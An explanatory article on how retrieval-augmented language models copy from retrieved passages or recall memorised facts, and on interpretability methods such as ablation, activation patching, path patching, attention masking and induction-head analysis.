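# How retrieval-augmented language models copy from retrieved text and detect whether it is relevant

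## Retrieved text, memorised facts and the parts of a transformer

A retrieval-augmented language model receives a question together with passages of text that a search system has fetched for that question. All the passages in one input make up the context. The model also has parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in its weights during training, so an answer can come from either the context or the weights. Researchers who study the inside of these models study how the computation draws an answer from one source or the other. A central question for them is whether some part of the model detects that a passage is irrelevant to the question and then suppresses copying from it.

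Take the question "What is the capital of Sweden?", which Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, put to a model together with different passages. One passage reads "In 1634, Stockholm became the official capital of Sweden", and it answers the question. Another reads "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy". It has the word "capital" and a city in the right slot, and nothing about Sweden. (It is also false; experimenters write such sentences on purpose.)

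With the Stockholm passage, the output "Stockholm" doesn't show whether the model copied the word or recalled it from training. With the Milan passage, "Milan" would be copied from the text, whereas "Stockholm" would be recalled from training. The model can also blend the passage with its memory or decline to answer.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the abbreviation RAG, reported both recall and blending. Its system correctly answered 11.8% of the items in Natural Questions, a standard question set, for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. When the system wrote a quiz clue that named the novel *The Sun Also Rises*, one passage strongly influenced the word "Sun", after which the influence spread evenly over the passages. The same kind of model without retrieval completed the title when given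 only "The Sun", so the RAG system apparently took the start of the title from the passage and completed it from its weights.

Whether a model declines to answer depends heavily on instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches it to follow requests. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave Gemma3-27B trivia questions that it could answer unaided, along with a passage retrieved for another question. The base model still answered 89.4% correctly, while the instruction-tuned version answered 1.7% correctly and declined 97.6% of the time. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) gave 12 models passages that looked relevant and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions whose passages lacked it. The two studies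 used different models as well as different passages, so the difference in their results has more than one possible cause.

### Retriever and generator

Lewis and colleagues divided their system into a retriever, which picks passages, and a generator, which writes the answer. The retriever turned the question and each of 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia into vectors, and picked the chunks whose vectors had the largest dot product with the question's vector. The generator read the question with one passage at a time. The system then averaged the predictions, with the retriever's scores as weights:

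p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

In this design, the weight of each passage is outside the generator, where anyone can read it directly. The next two designs have no such weight, so any weighing of passages must happen inside the generator.

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, trained a retriever and a generator jointly. The retriever learned from the generator's behaviour. In one variant, it learned to rank passages higher the more probable they made the correct answer. This training also gave the generator long practice with both good and bad retrieved text. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, used a much simpler method. They put the retrieved passage before the input of an ordinary language model and changed nothing else. On plain text prediction, this helped about as much as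 making the model two to three times larger.

Findings about a model trained with retrieval may not hold for an off-the-shelf model with retrieved text pasted into its prompt, or the reverse. Farahani and Johansson, who studied ATLAS, point out that it had to cope with poor passages during training, and that an off-the-shelf model may treat relevance differently.

The designs also differ in architecture. ATLAS uses an encoder-decoder model. The encoder processes each passage separately, with the question attached, and produces one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Each position can draw on every other position in the same passage and question. The decoder then generates the answer token by token, using the vectors from all the passages as one sequence. GPT-style models are decoder-only. One stack of layers processes the passage, question and answer as a single text, and each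 position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

This limits where a model could check a passage's relevance. The vectors for a passage's words can already reflect the question in ATLAS, but not in a decoder-only model that reads the passage first, because the question has not yet appeared at those positions. Such a model can compare the passage with the question only at the question's tokens or later.

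### Inside the generator

Both architectures are transformers, and nearly all the work on copying uses a vocabulary that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced. At every token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream. It starts as a vector for the token itself, and each layer adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer of a decoder-only model in two steps, here without the normalisation that precedes each step:

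$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{\text{old}} + \text{Attention}(\text{states at this and earlier positions})$$

$$x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The new state is the sum of the old state, the attention output and the MLP output. The MLP works on the state after attention has added to it, so it can respond to what attention has brought in from a passage.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head adds its own result to the stream. For position *i*, a head computes

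$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *d* is the size of the head. The matrix W<sub>QK</sub>, the QK circuit, compares the current position with each earlier one and sets the weights *a*, that is, where the head reads. The matrix W<sub>OV</sub>, the OV circuit, sets what the head writes once it has read there. A head that copies "Milan" needs a QK circuit that puts weight on the position of "Milan" and an OV circuit whose output favors the token "Milan". The weights of a head always add up to 1. A passage that attracts attention therefore takes it away from somewhere else, possibly from the question.

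The MLP transforms each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common view of it as a memory, in which one set of weights detects patterns in the state and another set adds a stored vector for each pattern detected. On this view, the MLPs are a natural place to look for memorised facts, but they are hard to interpret. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute this difficulty to networks packing many concepts into few neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

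After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by one more matrix to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Because the final state is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and we can calculate how much each head and MLP contributes to it.

A token's probability can fall even when its logit stays the same. Suppose "Stockholm" has a logit of 4 and "Milan" a logit of 0, and ignore all other tokens. The probability of "Stockholm" is then 98%. If a head copies "Milan" from a passage and raises its logit to 3, the probability of "Stockholm" falls to 73%, although its logit is still 4. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) stress that promoting a wrong token can explain a fall in the right answer's probability, but a fall in the right answer's logit needs a separate explanation.

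### What "relevant" can mean

The word covers at least three properties of a passage, and an experiment on one of them says little about the others.

A passage can be on the same topic as the question without being useful. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace this distinction to the information scientist William Cooper in 1971. They explain that search researchers optimized for topic over the following decades largely because annotators can judge it easily.

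A passage can be on topic without containing the answer. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "When was Parasite's director born?" A passage about an award that the film won in 2019 is on topic but doesn't help. A passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director is necessary, but it is sufficient only when combined with a second passage that gives his year of birth.

Or a passage can be useful to a particular model. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines this as a difference:

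usefulness = accuracy with the passage − accuracy without any passage

By this measure, the Stockholm passage has no usefulness for a model that already answers correctly, even though it is on topic and contains the answer. Usefulness can also be negative. Chen and colleagues cite tests by Joren and colleagues (2025) in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) reports a small positive correlation between being on topic and being useful.

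When researchers study the inside of models, the distinction most likely to mislead them is between a passage that is on topic and one that contains the answer. Chen and colleagues scored passages in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, by the share of the question's words that occur in the passage. This crude score separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, at 0.993, where chance is 0.5. It fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones people had written about the same passage. An attention head that tracked only word overlap would therefore look like a relevance detector in any experiment whose irrelevant passages were far off topic.

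### The passages that experimenters use

Kukreja and colleagues sort passages into five types. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", and they measure how much each passage raises or lowers the logit of "Berlin".

| Type | What it contains | Example | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-bearing ("golden") | The true answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
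| Counterfactual | A false answer of the same kind | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related | The same relation, for another entity | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | A coherent statement on an unrelated subject | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Random | An arbitrary word or string | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

The related passage raises the logit of "Berlin" even though it doesn't contain the word, presumably because it serves as an example of the task. A longer irrelevant sentence about computers and simulations lowers the logit by 2.3, about as much as the false claim about Munich does.

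Many experiments use counterfactual passages because they separate copying from recall. These passages do little to test whether a model checks relevance. "The capital of Germany is Munich" is on topic and has the form of an answer, so a working relevance check would accept it, and outputting "Munich" is not evidence that the model failed to detect relevance. Related and irrelevant passages are a better way to test for a relevance check.

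Papers define these names differently, especially "random". Yeh and Li use it for a passage retrieved for a different question. Such a passage is coherent prose and would count as irrelevant in the table. Their "distracting" passages resemble the question in meaning but do not support the answer. *The Power of Noise* (2024) uses "random" for documents drawn at random from the whole collection. It found, unexpectedly, that adding them to a document containing the answer did not lower accuracy, and some of its experiments showed gains of up to about 35%. A re-test, *The Powerless Noise* (2026), found that these gains vanish in several modern instruction-tuned models and attributes most of the gains to settings used when running the models. Results about "random" text therefore need to be reported with the definition, model and settings used.

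### A relevance check or a competition

Farahani and Johansson proposed that ATLAS first evaluates whether the passage is relevant and then copies from it. The more general hypothesis is that some component computes a signal from the match between question and passage, and this signal permits or blocks copying. The rival hypothesis is that, without any such component, some heads promote tokens from the passage regardless of what it is about, other components promote the memorised answer, and the model outputs the token with the larger total score.

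Let *c* be the support that copying can give to "Milan" and *m* the support that memory gives to "Stockholm", ignoring everything else. If copying and memory simply compete, the model outputs "Milan" when *c* > *m*. If the model also checks relevance, it outputs "Milan" when *g* × *c* > *m*, where *g* is close to 1 for a passage relevant to the question and close to 0 for an irrelevant one.

Contributions to the logits add up in every transformer, whether or not it checks for relevance, so this additivity is not evidence of competition. The issue is whether the size of the copying term depends on how relevant the passage is to the question. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits logits into contributions from individual components, and splits each attention head's contribution further by the tokens it reads from, but only for facts recalled from memory. Extending this additive account to retrieved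 passages would need separate evidence.

The hypotheses predict different results for the Milan passage about Italy. Under pure competition, the passage should raise the logit for "Milan" about as much as a passage about Sweden would, even if the final answer is still "Stockholm". With a relevance check, the increase should be small. The predictions differ more for obscure questions, where *m* is low. Under pure competition the model should then output the irrelevant token, while with a check it should not, however weak the memory. Interventions inside the model provide another test. If a check exists, changing only its signal should switch copying on for an irrelevant passage, or off for a relevant one. Under pure competition no component can do this, and removing one removes only its own contribution. Experimenters run such tests by ablation (removing a component's contribution) and activation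 patching (inserting a value recorded on another input).

A middle position follows from the attention formula, in which the weights *a* multiply the OV circuit's output. If a copying head's QK circuit responds to a match between the question's subject and the words around a candidate answer, the head will copy less from a passage about Italy without a separate component to suppress the copying. One could call this a soft check or a competition with unequal weights, and much of the apparent disagreement may be about which term to use.

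Researchers look for traces of relevance in the residual stream with a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states. Sawant and Krejčí note that a probe can detect information without showing how, or whether, the model uses it. A trace is therefore evidence that the model checks relevance only if altering the trace changes what the model copies.

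## How ablation and patching locate a component

To find out which part of a model copies "Milan" from a passage, researchers change one part of the computation, run the model again and compare the outputs. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that such comparisons are easier in a model than in medicine, because an experimenter can run the same model on the same text with and without a change, while a doctor cannot observe how the same patient would have done on a different drug.

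### Ablation

Ablation replaces what an attention head or an MLP adds to the residual stream, usually with zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other text.

The simplest ablation replaces a component's output with zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The results were noisy, and the researchers suspect this is because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. Zeroing the head removes that constant along with the information about the names.

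Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts, which erases whatever differs between the texts and preserves whatever they share. The choice of texts determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The average kept the information that a name stood in a given place, but lost which name it was and the fact that one name occurred twice. In a retrieval experiment, averaging over many passages about capitals would erase which city the passage names, while averaging over passages on every subject would also erase the fact that it names a city.

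In resampling, the experimenter replaces the component's output with its output on another text, drawn at random, and repeats this with many texts. Each replacement is then a value the model produces, while an average may not be. Zeros are the least natural of the three replacements. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, recommends zero ablation only when no suitable second text is available to take values from.

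### Activation patching

Ablating a component can disturb everything it does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the text "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's internal states reflect that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location, and an ablation may damage any of these. Activation patching is more selective because the replacement value comes from a second text the experimenter chooses. A value recorded on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language, while one recorded on the Italian version of the original text changes only the language.

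Vig and colleagues took the underlying theory from causal mediation analysis in statistics. Suppose a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects the disease too. The part of the drug's effect that runs through aspirin is the indirect effect, and aspirin is the mediator. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

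Let *X* be the input, with two versions that we call 0 and 1. Let *M* be the value of the component and *Y* some measure of the output. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(X{=}1) - Y(X{=}0)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(X{=}0,\ M \text{ from } X{=}1) - Y(X{=}0)$$

The total effect is the change in the output when the input changes from input 0 to input 1. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the model receives input 0 but the component takes the value it had on input 1. Vig and colleagues measured these effects as proportional changes to study gender bias, whereas Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used plain differences in probability in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

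For retrieved text, Farahani and Johansson set *Y* to the logarithm of the probability of the counterfactual answer divided by the probability of the true one. If each answer is a single token, this is simply the difference between their logits, because the softmax divides both by the same sum:

$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{Milan})}{P(\text{Stockholm})} = \text{logit}(\text{Milan}) - \text{logit}(\text{Stockholm})$$

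Measuring an indirect effect takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the input that produces the behaviour under study, and the experimenter records the component's output.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives an altered input that no longer produces the behaviour.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted input again, but with the recorded clean value in place of the component's own output. Everything after the component then runs as usual.

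To compare results across questions, researchers often divide the indirect effect by the total effect. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, define the result on a logit difference as

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The value can be negative if the component works against the behaviour. It becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, because the denominator is close to zero.

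Suppose an experimenter is studying how a model copies "Milan" from a false passage when asked "What is the capital of Sweden?" The clean run is the one with the false passage, because copying is the behaviour under study. The experimenter patches one attention head.

| Run | City that the passage names as Sweden's capital | Output of the head | Logit of "Milan" | Logit of "Stockholm" | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
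| Clean | Milan | Its own | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Corrupted | Stockholm | Its own | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| Patched | Stockholm | From the clean run | 2.5 | 6.5 | −4 |

The total effect is 2 − (−6) = 8. The indirect effect through the head is −4 − (−6) = 2. The normalised effect is 2/8, so this head alone accounts for 25% of the passage's effect.

The result depends on how the experimenter measures the output. The patched run still produces "Stockholm", so a count of correct answers would show no effect. If we consider only the tokens "Milan" and "Stockholm", the probability of "Milan" is 0.2% in the corrupted run, 1.8% in the patched run and 88% in the clean run, so the head's share is about 2% on that measure. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add to logits, while the same addition can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty. They also advise checking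 the two logits separately, since a patch that only damages the model can lower one answer's logit and so appear to favor the other answer. In the example, 1.5 of the 2 points come from a higher "Milan" logit and 0.5 from a lower "Stockholm" logit.

Researchers repeat the patched run for every component of interest and average the results over many questions. They sometimes restore several layers at once, as Farahani and Johansson did with six consecutive layers of MLPs or attention. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that this produces more pronounced peaks than patching the layers one by one and adding up the effects. We can't attribute such a peak to any single layer in the group.

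### How to make the corrupted input

Patching can only locate components whose output differs between the clean and the corrupted input, so the choice of corruption determines which components the experiment can find.

Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the input to the first layer. The model could then no longer reliably identify the subject. They restored one internal state at a time to find which states were enough to recover the answer. Farahani and Johansson added noise to a retrieved passage instead. In a passage about the capital of Iran, they replaced "Tehran" with "Rome", then added noise to "Iran" or to the words that express the relation. They added no noise to the candidate answer, "Rome", so the experiment tested whether the model needs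 the surrounding words to copy it.

A drawback of noise is that it produces vectors the model never receives in normal use. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped names on factual sentences in GPT-2 XL, and the highest peak was two to five times higher with noise. The amount of noise also matters. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) compared a model's use of memory with and without a passage. They added noise to only the subject when there was no passage, but to both the subject and the passage when there was one. The two conditions therefore differ in how much of the input was damaged, as well as in whether a passage was present.

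Swapping one entity for another avoids unnatural inputs. In the invented example, the experimenter replaces "Stockholm" with "Milan" and leaves the rest of the passage alone. This helps identify which components carry the identity of the answer, but it cannot locate a relevance check. Both passages are on topic, so a component that detects relevance would have much the same output in both runs, and swapping one output for the other would change little. To look for such a component, the experimenter can keep "Milan" in both passages and change the country, so that Milan is described as the capital of Sweden in one and of Italy in the other.

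Liu and colleagues swapped the whole passage because, they argue, changing a few words is seldom enough to make a real document irrelevant. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a document answers a query, using a relevant document in the clean run and an unsuitable search result in the corrupted run, and measured the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". However, two whole documents differ in topic, names and wording, so a component with a large effect could be responding to any of these. The model was also asked to judge relevance, and a model that is only answering a question may not use the same components.

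Patching individual positions also requires the two inputs to line up token by token. Liu and colleagues cut the longer document to the length of the shorter one. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) studied a search model and used a filler word instead. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they added "snowfall" to the end of one copy of a document and "a" to the end of the other. This isolates the effect of one more occurrence of a query word, a much narrower property than relevance.

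### Inserting a value and removing one

The three-run procedure inserts a clean value into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call "denoising". They call the reverse, inserting a corrupted value into a clean run, "noising", and stress that the two are not mirror images. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while removing the clean value, by noising or ablation, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

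Suppose a model copies "Milan" only if a copying head attends to the word and a relevance signal allows the copying. The corrupted passage is about computers, so both conditions fail. Restoring only the relevance signal has no effect, because there is no "Milan" to copy. Restoring only the copying head's output also has no effect if the relevance signal acts later in the model and blocks that output. But removing either one from the clean run stops the copying, so only removal, the test for necessity, would locate both parts.

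Ablation can miss a head that patching finds when two heads each copy "Milan" and either is enough. Removing one head changes little because the other still copies the word, but inserting the clean output of either head into the corrupted run restores the copying. Wang and colleagues found a stronger form of this redundancy, in which certain heads began performing a task only after ablation disabled the heads that normally did it.

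When a component's effect is partial, the two tests can also give different effect sizes. In the invented example, suppose that putting the head's output from the Stockholm run into the Milan run lowers *Y* from 2 to −1. That is a loss of 3 points out of 8, or 37.5%, while inserting the head's clean value restored only 25%. This could happen if a later component amplifies the head's output only when the passage contains "Milan".

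A component can be sufficient to restore an answer even when earlier components are also necessary, because a late component's clean value may already contain all their results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head first moves information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the combination to produce "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, even though the circuit also needs the head. Similarly, a component that is sufficient for copying "Milan" may come well after the computation that determined whether to copy.

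### Path patching

When an experimenter patches a head, the change spreads to every later component that reads from the residual stream. The head may promote "Milan" itself, or it may only alter where another head reads. To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes the route from a sender to a receiver and leaves the other routes alone. The sender is an attention head. The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream or one of the three inputs of another head: the query (what the head computes from the current position), the key (what it compares the query with at an earlier position) or the value (what it takes from there). The procedure is as follows:

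1. Run the model on the original text and on a second text, and record the outputs of all heads.
2. Run it on the original text again. Give the sender its output from the second text, and hold every other head at its original output.
3. Record what the receiver would now receive.
4. Run the original text once more with only that input to the receiver changed, and let everything after it run as usual.

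Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route through them. The MLPs still recompute their outputs, so a "direct" route in this method may pass through them.

This method can test for a relevance check. The sender is a head that seems to register relevance, and the receiver is the query of a copying head. In the original passage, Milan is the capital of Sweden, and in the second passage it is the capital of Italy. If the sender controls copying by directing where the copying head attends, patching the route between them should reduce the copying. If the sender instead promotes "Stockholm" directly, patching that route should have no effect, while patching the route from the sender to the final state should change the answer.

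Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Consider a network with two layers, *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub>, each of which adds its result to a running sum. Its output is

$$f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input *x* occurs four times, once for each route through the network. Labelling the occurrences separately gives

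$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test the claim that the second layer makes no use of the first, the experimenter puts a different text into *x*<sub>3</sub> and leaves the other three alone. If the claim is right, the output stays the same. For larger claims, the experimenter replaces the input on every route that the explanation treats as unimportant, and calculates

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the unimportant routes replaced}}{\text{average change with all routes replaced}}$$

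Researchers can use this score to compare explanations of the same behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first tested a simple explanation of how a two-layer model continues repeated phrases, which scored 28.2%. Adding more routes to the explanation raised its score to 48.6%.

### Attention masking

Ablating a head removes everything it writes, while attention masking only stops it from reading certain positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call this masking "attention knockout" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. A head computes a score for each position it could read, and the softmax converts these scores into weights. The experimenter sets a blocked position's score to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight becomes exactly zero. The weights still add up to 1, so the head reads more from the remaining positions. For example,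 masking can stop a head from reading "Milan" while still letting it read the question.

According to Geva and colleagues, restoring states, as Meng and colleagues do, shows where a model holds information, whereas blocking attention shows where that information has to travel. For example, when Wadhwa and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the answer in the passage, the probability of that answer fell by up to 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. Blocking attention to the subject of the question lowered it by less than 5%.

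Blocking a single layer is seldom enough, because the final position may pick up the same information one layer later. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked windows of nine layers in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and five layers in the 28-layer GPT-J, masking every head in each layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocks several layers for another reason, which is that information can also reach the final position through a third position that attended to the blocked one. Wider windows disrupt more of the normal computation, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers as a control. If masking the passage reduces copying but masking an equal number of unrelated positions does not, general damage is unlikely to explain the reduction.

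### Measures that change nothing

Researchers also examine a model without intervening. These measures are cheap, and researchers often use them to choose which components to patch.

Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not what it does with the information. Wang and colleagues found some heads that attend to a name and raise its logit, and others that attend to a name and lower its logit. A head that attends strongly to "Milan" could therefore be copying the word or suppressing it.

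Direct logit attribution measures what a head writes. Let *h* be the head's output at the final position, and let *u* be the vector in the model's last matrix that belongs to a given token. The head's direct contribution to *Y* is then

$$h \cdot (u_{\text{Milan}} - u_{\text{Stockholm}})$$

The result is only approximate in most models because they normalise the final state before applying the last matrix. It also leaves out a head's effects through later components. A relevance head that works by redirecting a copying head could have a direct contribution of zero, even though ablating the relevance head would change the answer.

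The logit lens applies the model's last matrix to a state from a middle layer, as if the computation ended there. Geva and colleagues did this in layer 40 of GPT-2 at the last token of "Iron Man", and the top-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The method works well for content that corresponds to words, but it may well miss a relevance signal, which need not resemble any token in the vocabulary.

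A probe can look for such a signal. The experimenter collects states from one layer and position, labels each according to whether the passage was relevant, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. In the simplest case the classifier computes

$$P(\text{relevant}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where *x* is the state, and *w* and *b* are numbers that training adjusts. High accuracy on new passages shows that the state contains something that goes along with relevance, though not that the model uses it. Vig and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how much the model had worked out and how much the classifier learned for itself.

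## How an attention head copies a token

An attention head copies a token by using its QK circuit to attend to the token's position and its OV circuit to write the token's identity. The unembedding (the model's last matrix) then turns what the head wrote into a higher logit for the same token.

### One copying step

Take a model whose vocabulary has only three tokens, "Milan", "Stockholm" and "is". Its residual stream holds three numbers, one per token, so the vector for "Milan" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "Stockholm" is (0, 1, 0) and the vector for "is" is (0, 0, 1). The unembedding leaves these numbers unchanged, so each of them is also a logit. (Real models represent tens of thousands of tokens with a few thousand numbers, and no token has a number to itself.)

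The text so far is "Milan Stockholm is", and the head is working at the last position. Suppose its QK circuit gives the three positions scores of 2.08, 0 and 0. The softmax raises *e* to each score, which gives 8, 1 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 10. The attention weights are therefore 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

The OV circuit determines what the head writes for each token it reads:

| Token read | Effect on "Milan" | Effect on "Stockholm" | Effect on "is" |
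|---|---|---|---|
| "Milan" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Stockholm" | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| "is" | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The head's output is the average of the three rows, weighted by attention:

$$0.8\,(4, 1, 0) + 0.1\,(1, 4, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 0, 2) = (3.3,\ 1.2,\ 0.2)$$

If the rest of the model gives the three tokens logits of 0, 3 and 0, the head changes them to 3.3, 4.2 and 0.2. The probability of "Milan" rises from 5% to 29%, although the model still outputs "Stockholm".

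### How to tell that a head copies

Elhage and colleagues proposed a test that uses only the model's weights. For a real model, the table above becomes a matrix with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$M = W_E\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

W<sub>E</sub> contains the tokens' embeddings and W<sub>U</sub> is the unembedding. Apart from normalisation, each entry is the change in one token's logit when the head puts all its attention on another token, or on the same one. With 50,000 tokens the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens *v* that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor:

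$$vM = \lambda v$$

If λ is positive, reading that combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. In the three-token example, the eigenvalues are 5 for (1, 1, 0), 3 for (1, −1, 0) and 2 for (0, 0, 1). All three are positive, as we would expect from a copying head.

Even when all the eigenvalues are positive, reading a token can lower that token's logit. Suppose a two-token model had the rows (4, 2) for "Milan" and (−3, −1) for "Stockholm". The eigenvalues would be 1 and 2, but reading "Stockholm" would lower the logit for "Stockholm" by 1.

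Calculating the eigenvalues also takes a lot of compute. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), a method for detecting answers that retrieved passages do not support, estimates the share of positive eigenvalues from the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. This sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues, but one large positive eigenvalue can make it positive even when several smaller ones are negative. *ReDeEP* therefore combines the sum with bounds on where the eigenvalues can lie.

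A further problem is that *M* treats each position as if it held only its token's embedding. By the middle layers, attention and MLPs have added much else. A test on the running model avoids this assumption. The experimenter replaces the value that the head reads at one position and holds all the attention weights fixed. In the example, replacing the value of "Milan" with that of "Stockholm" gives

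$$0.8\,(1, 4, 0) + 0.1\,(1, 4, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 0, 2) = (0.9,\ 3.6,\ 0.2)$$

The head now promotes "Stockholm" instead. Because the attention weights have not changed, the difference must come from the OV circuit.

Kukreja and colleagues ran this test on ten heads in each of five models, using pairs of prompts that differed in one token. In every model, what the heads took from the changed position shifted towards the new token and away from the old one, more strongly than in control heads. The shift in the heads' full output at the final position was also positive, but so small that they report it in thousandths. They had chosen the ten heads because these heads write the identity of the tokens they read, so the test confirms how the heads work but doesn't show how common they are.

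### The induction circuit

The example took the attention scores as given. In a real model, the best-understood way of producing them is induction, which continues a pattern that has occurred before. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A has just occurred again, an induction head promotes B:

$$[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

In the text "Lena Holm lives in Malmö. Yesterday Lena", A is "Lena" and B is "Holm". Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs how two heads in different layers complete the name:

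1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Holm" attends one position back and writes information about "Lena" into the residual stream at "Holm".
2. In the second layer, the induction head works at the second "Lena". Its QK circuit compares the current token with what the previous-token head wrote at each earlier position. The match is at "Holm", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV circuit writes the identity of "Holm", which raises its logit.

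The matching step depends on one term in the attention score. Let *e*(*t*) be the embedding of a token and *P* the OV matrix of the previous-token head. The state at position *j* then contains both *e*(*t<sub>j</sub>*) and *e*(*t<sub>j−1</sub>*)*P*, and the score that position *i* gives to position *j* contains

$$e(t_i)\; W_{QK}\; P^{\mathsf T}\, e(t_{j-1})^{\mathsf T}$$

This term is large when the current token is the same as the token before position *j*. The term does not depend on the token at *j*, so "Holm" does not affect whether the head attends to position *j* through this term, although "Holm" does determine what the head writes.

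Induction needs two layers because B and the second A share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The previous-token head must put A's identity at B's position before another head can find it there.

The rule works for any A and B, even in random text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. During the second copy, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy ("prefix matching") and must raise that token's logit ("copying"). Different circuits can meet this definition. In GPT-2, they found signs of a circuit that finds the earlier A and uses its position number to attend to the next token.

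Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for the role of induction heads in small models without MLPs, but mainly correlations in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the causal evidence by setting the output of all induction heads to zero while models learned to predict synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

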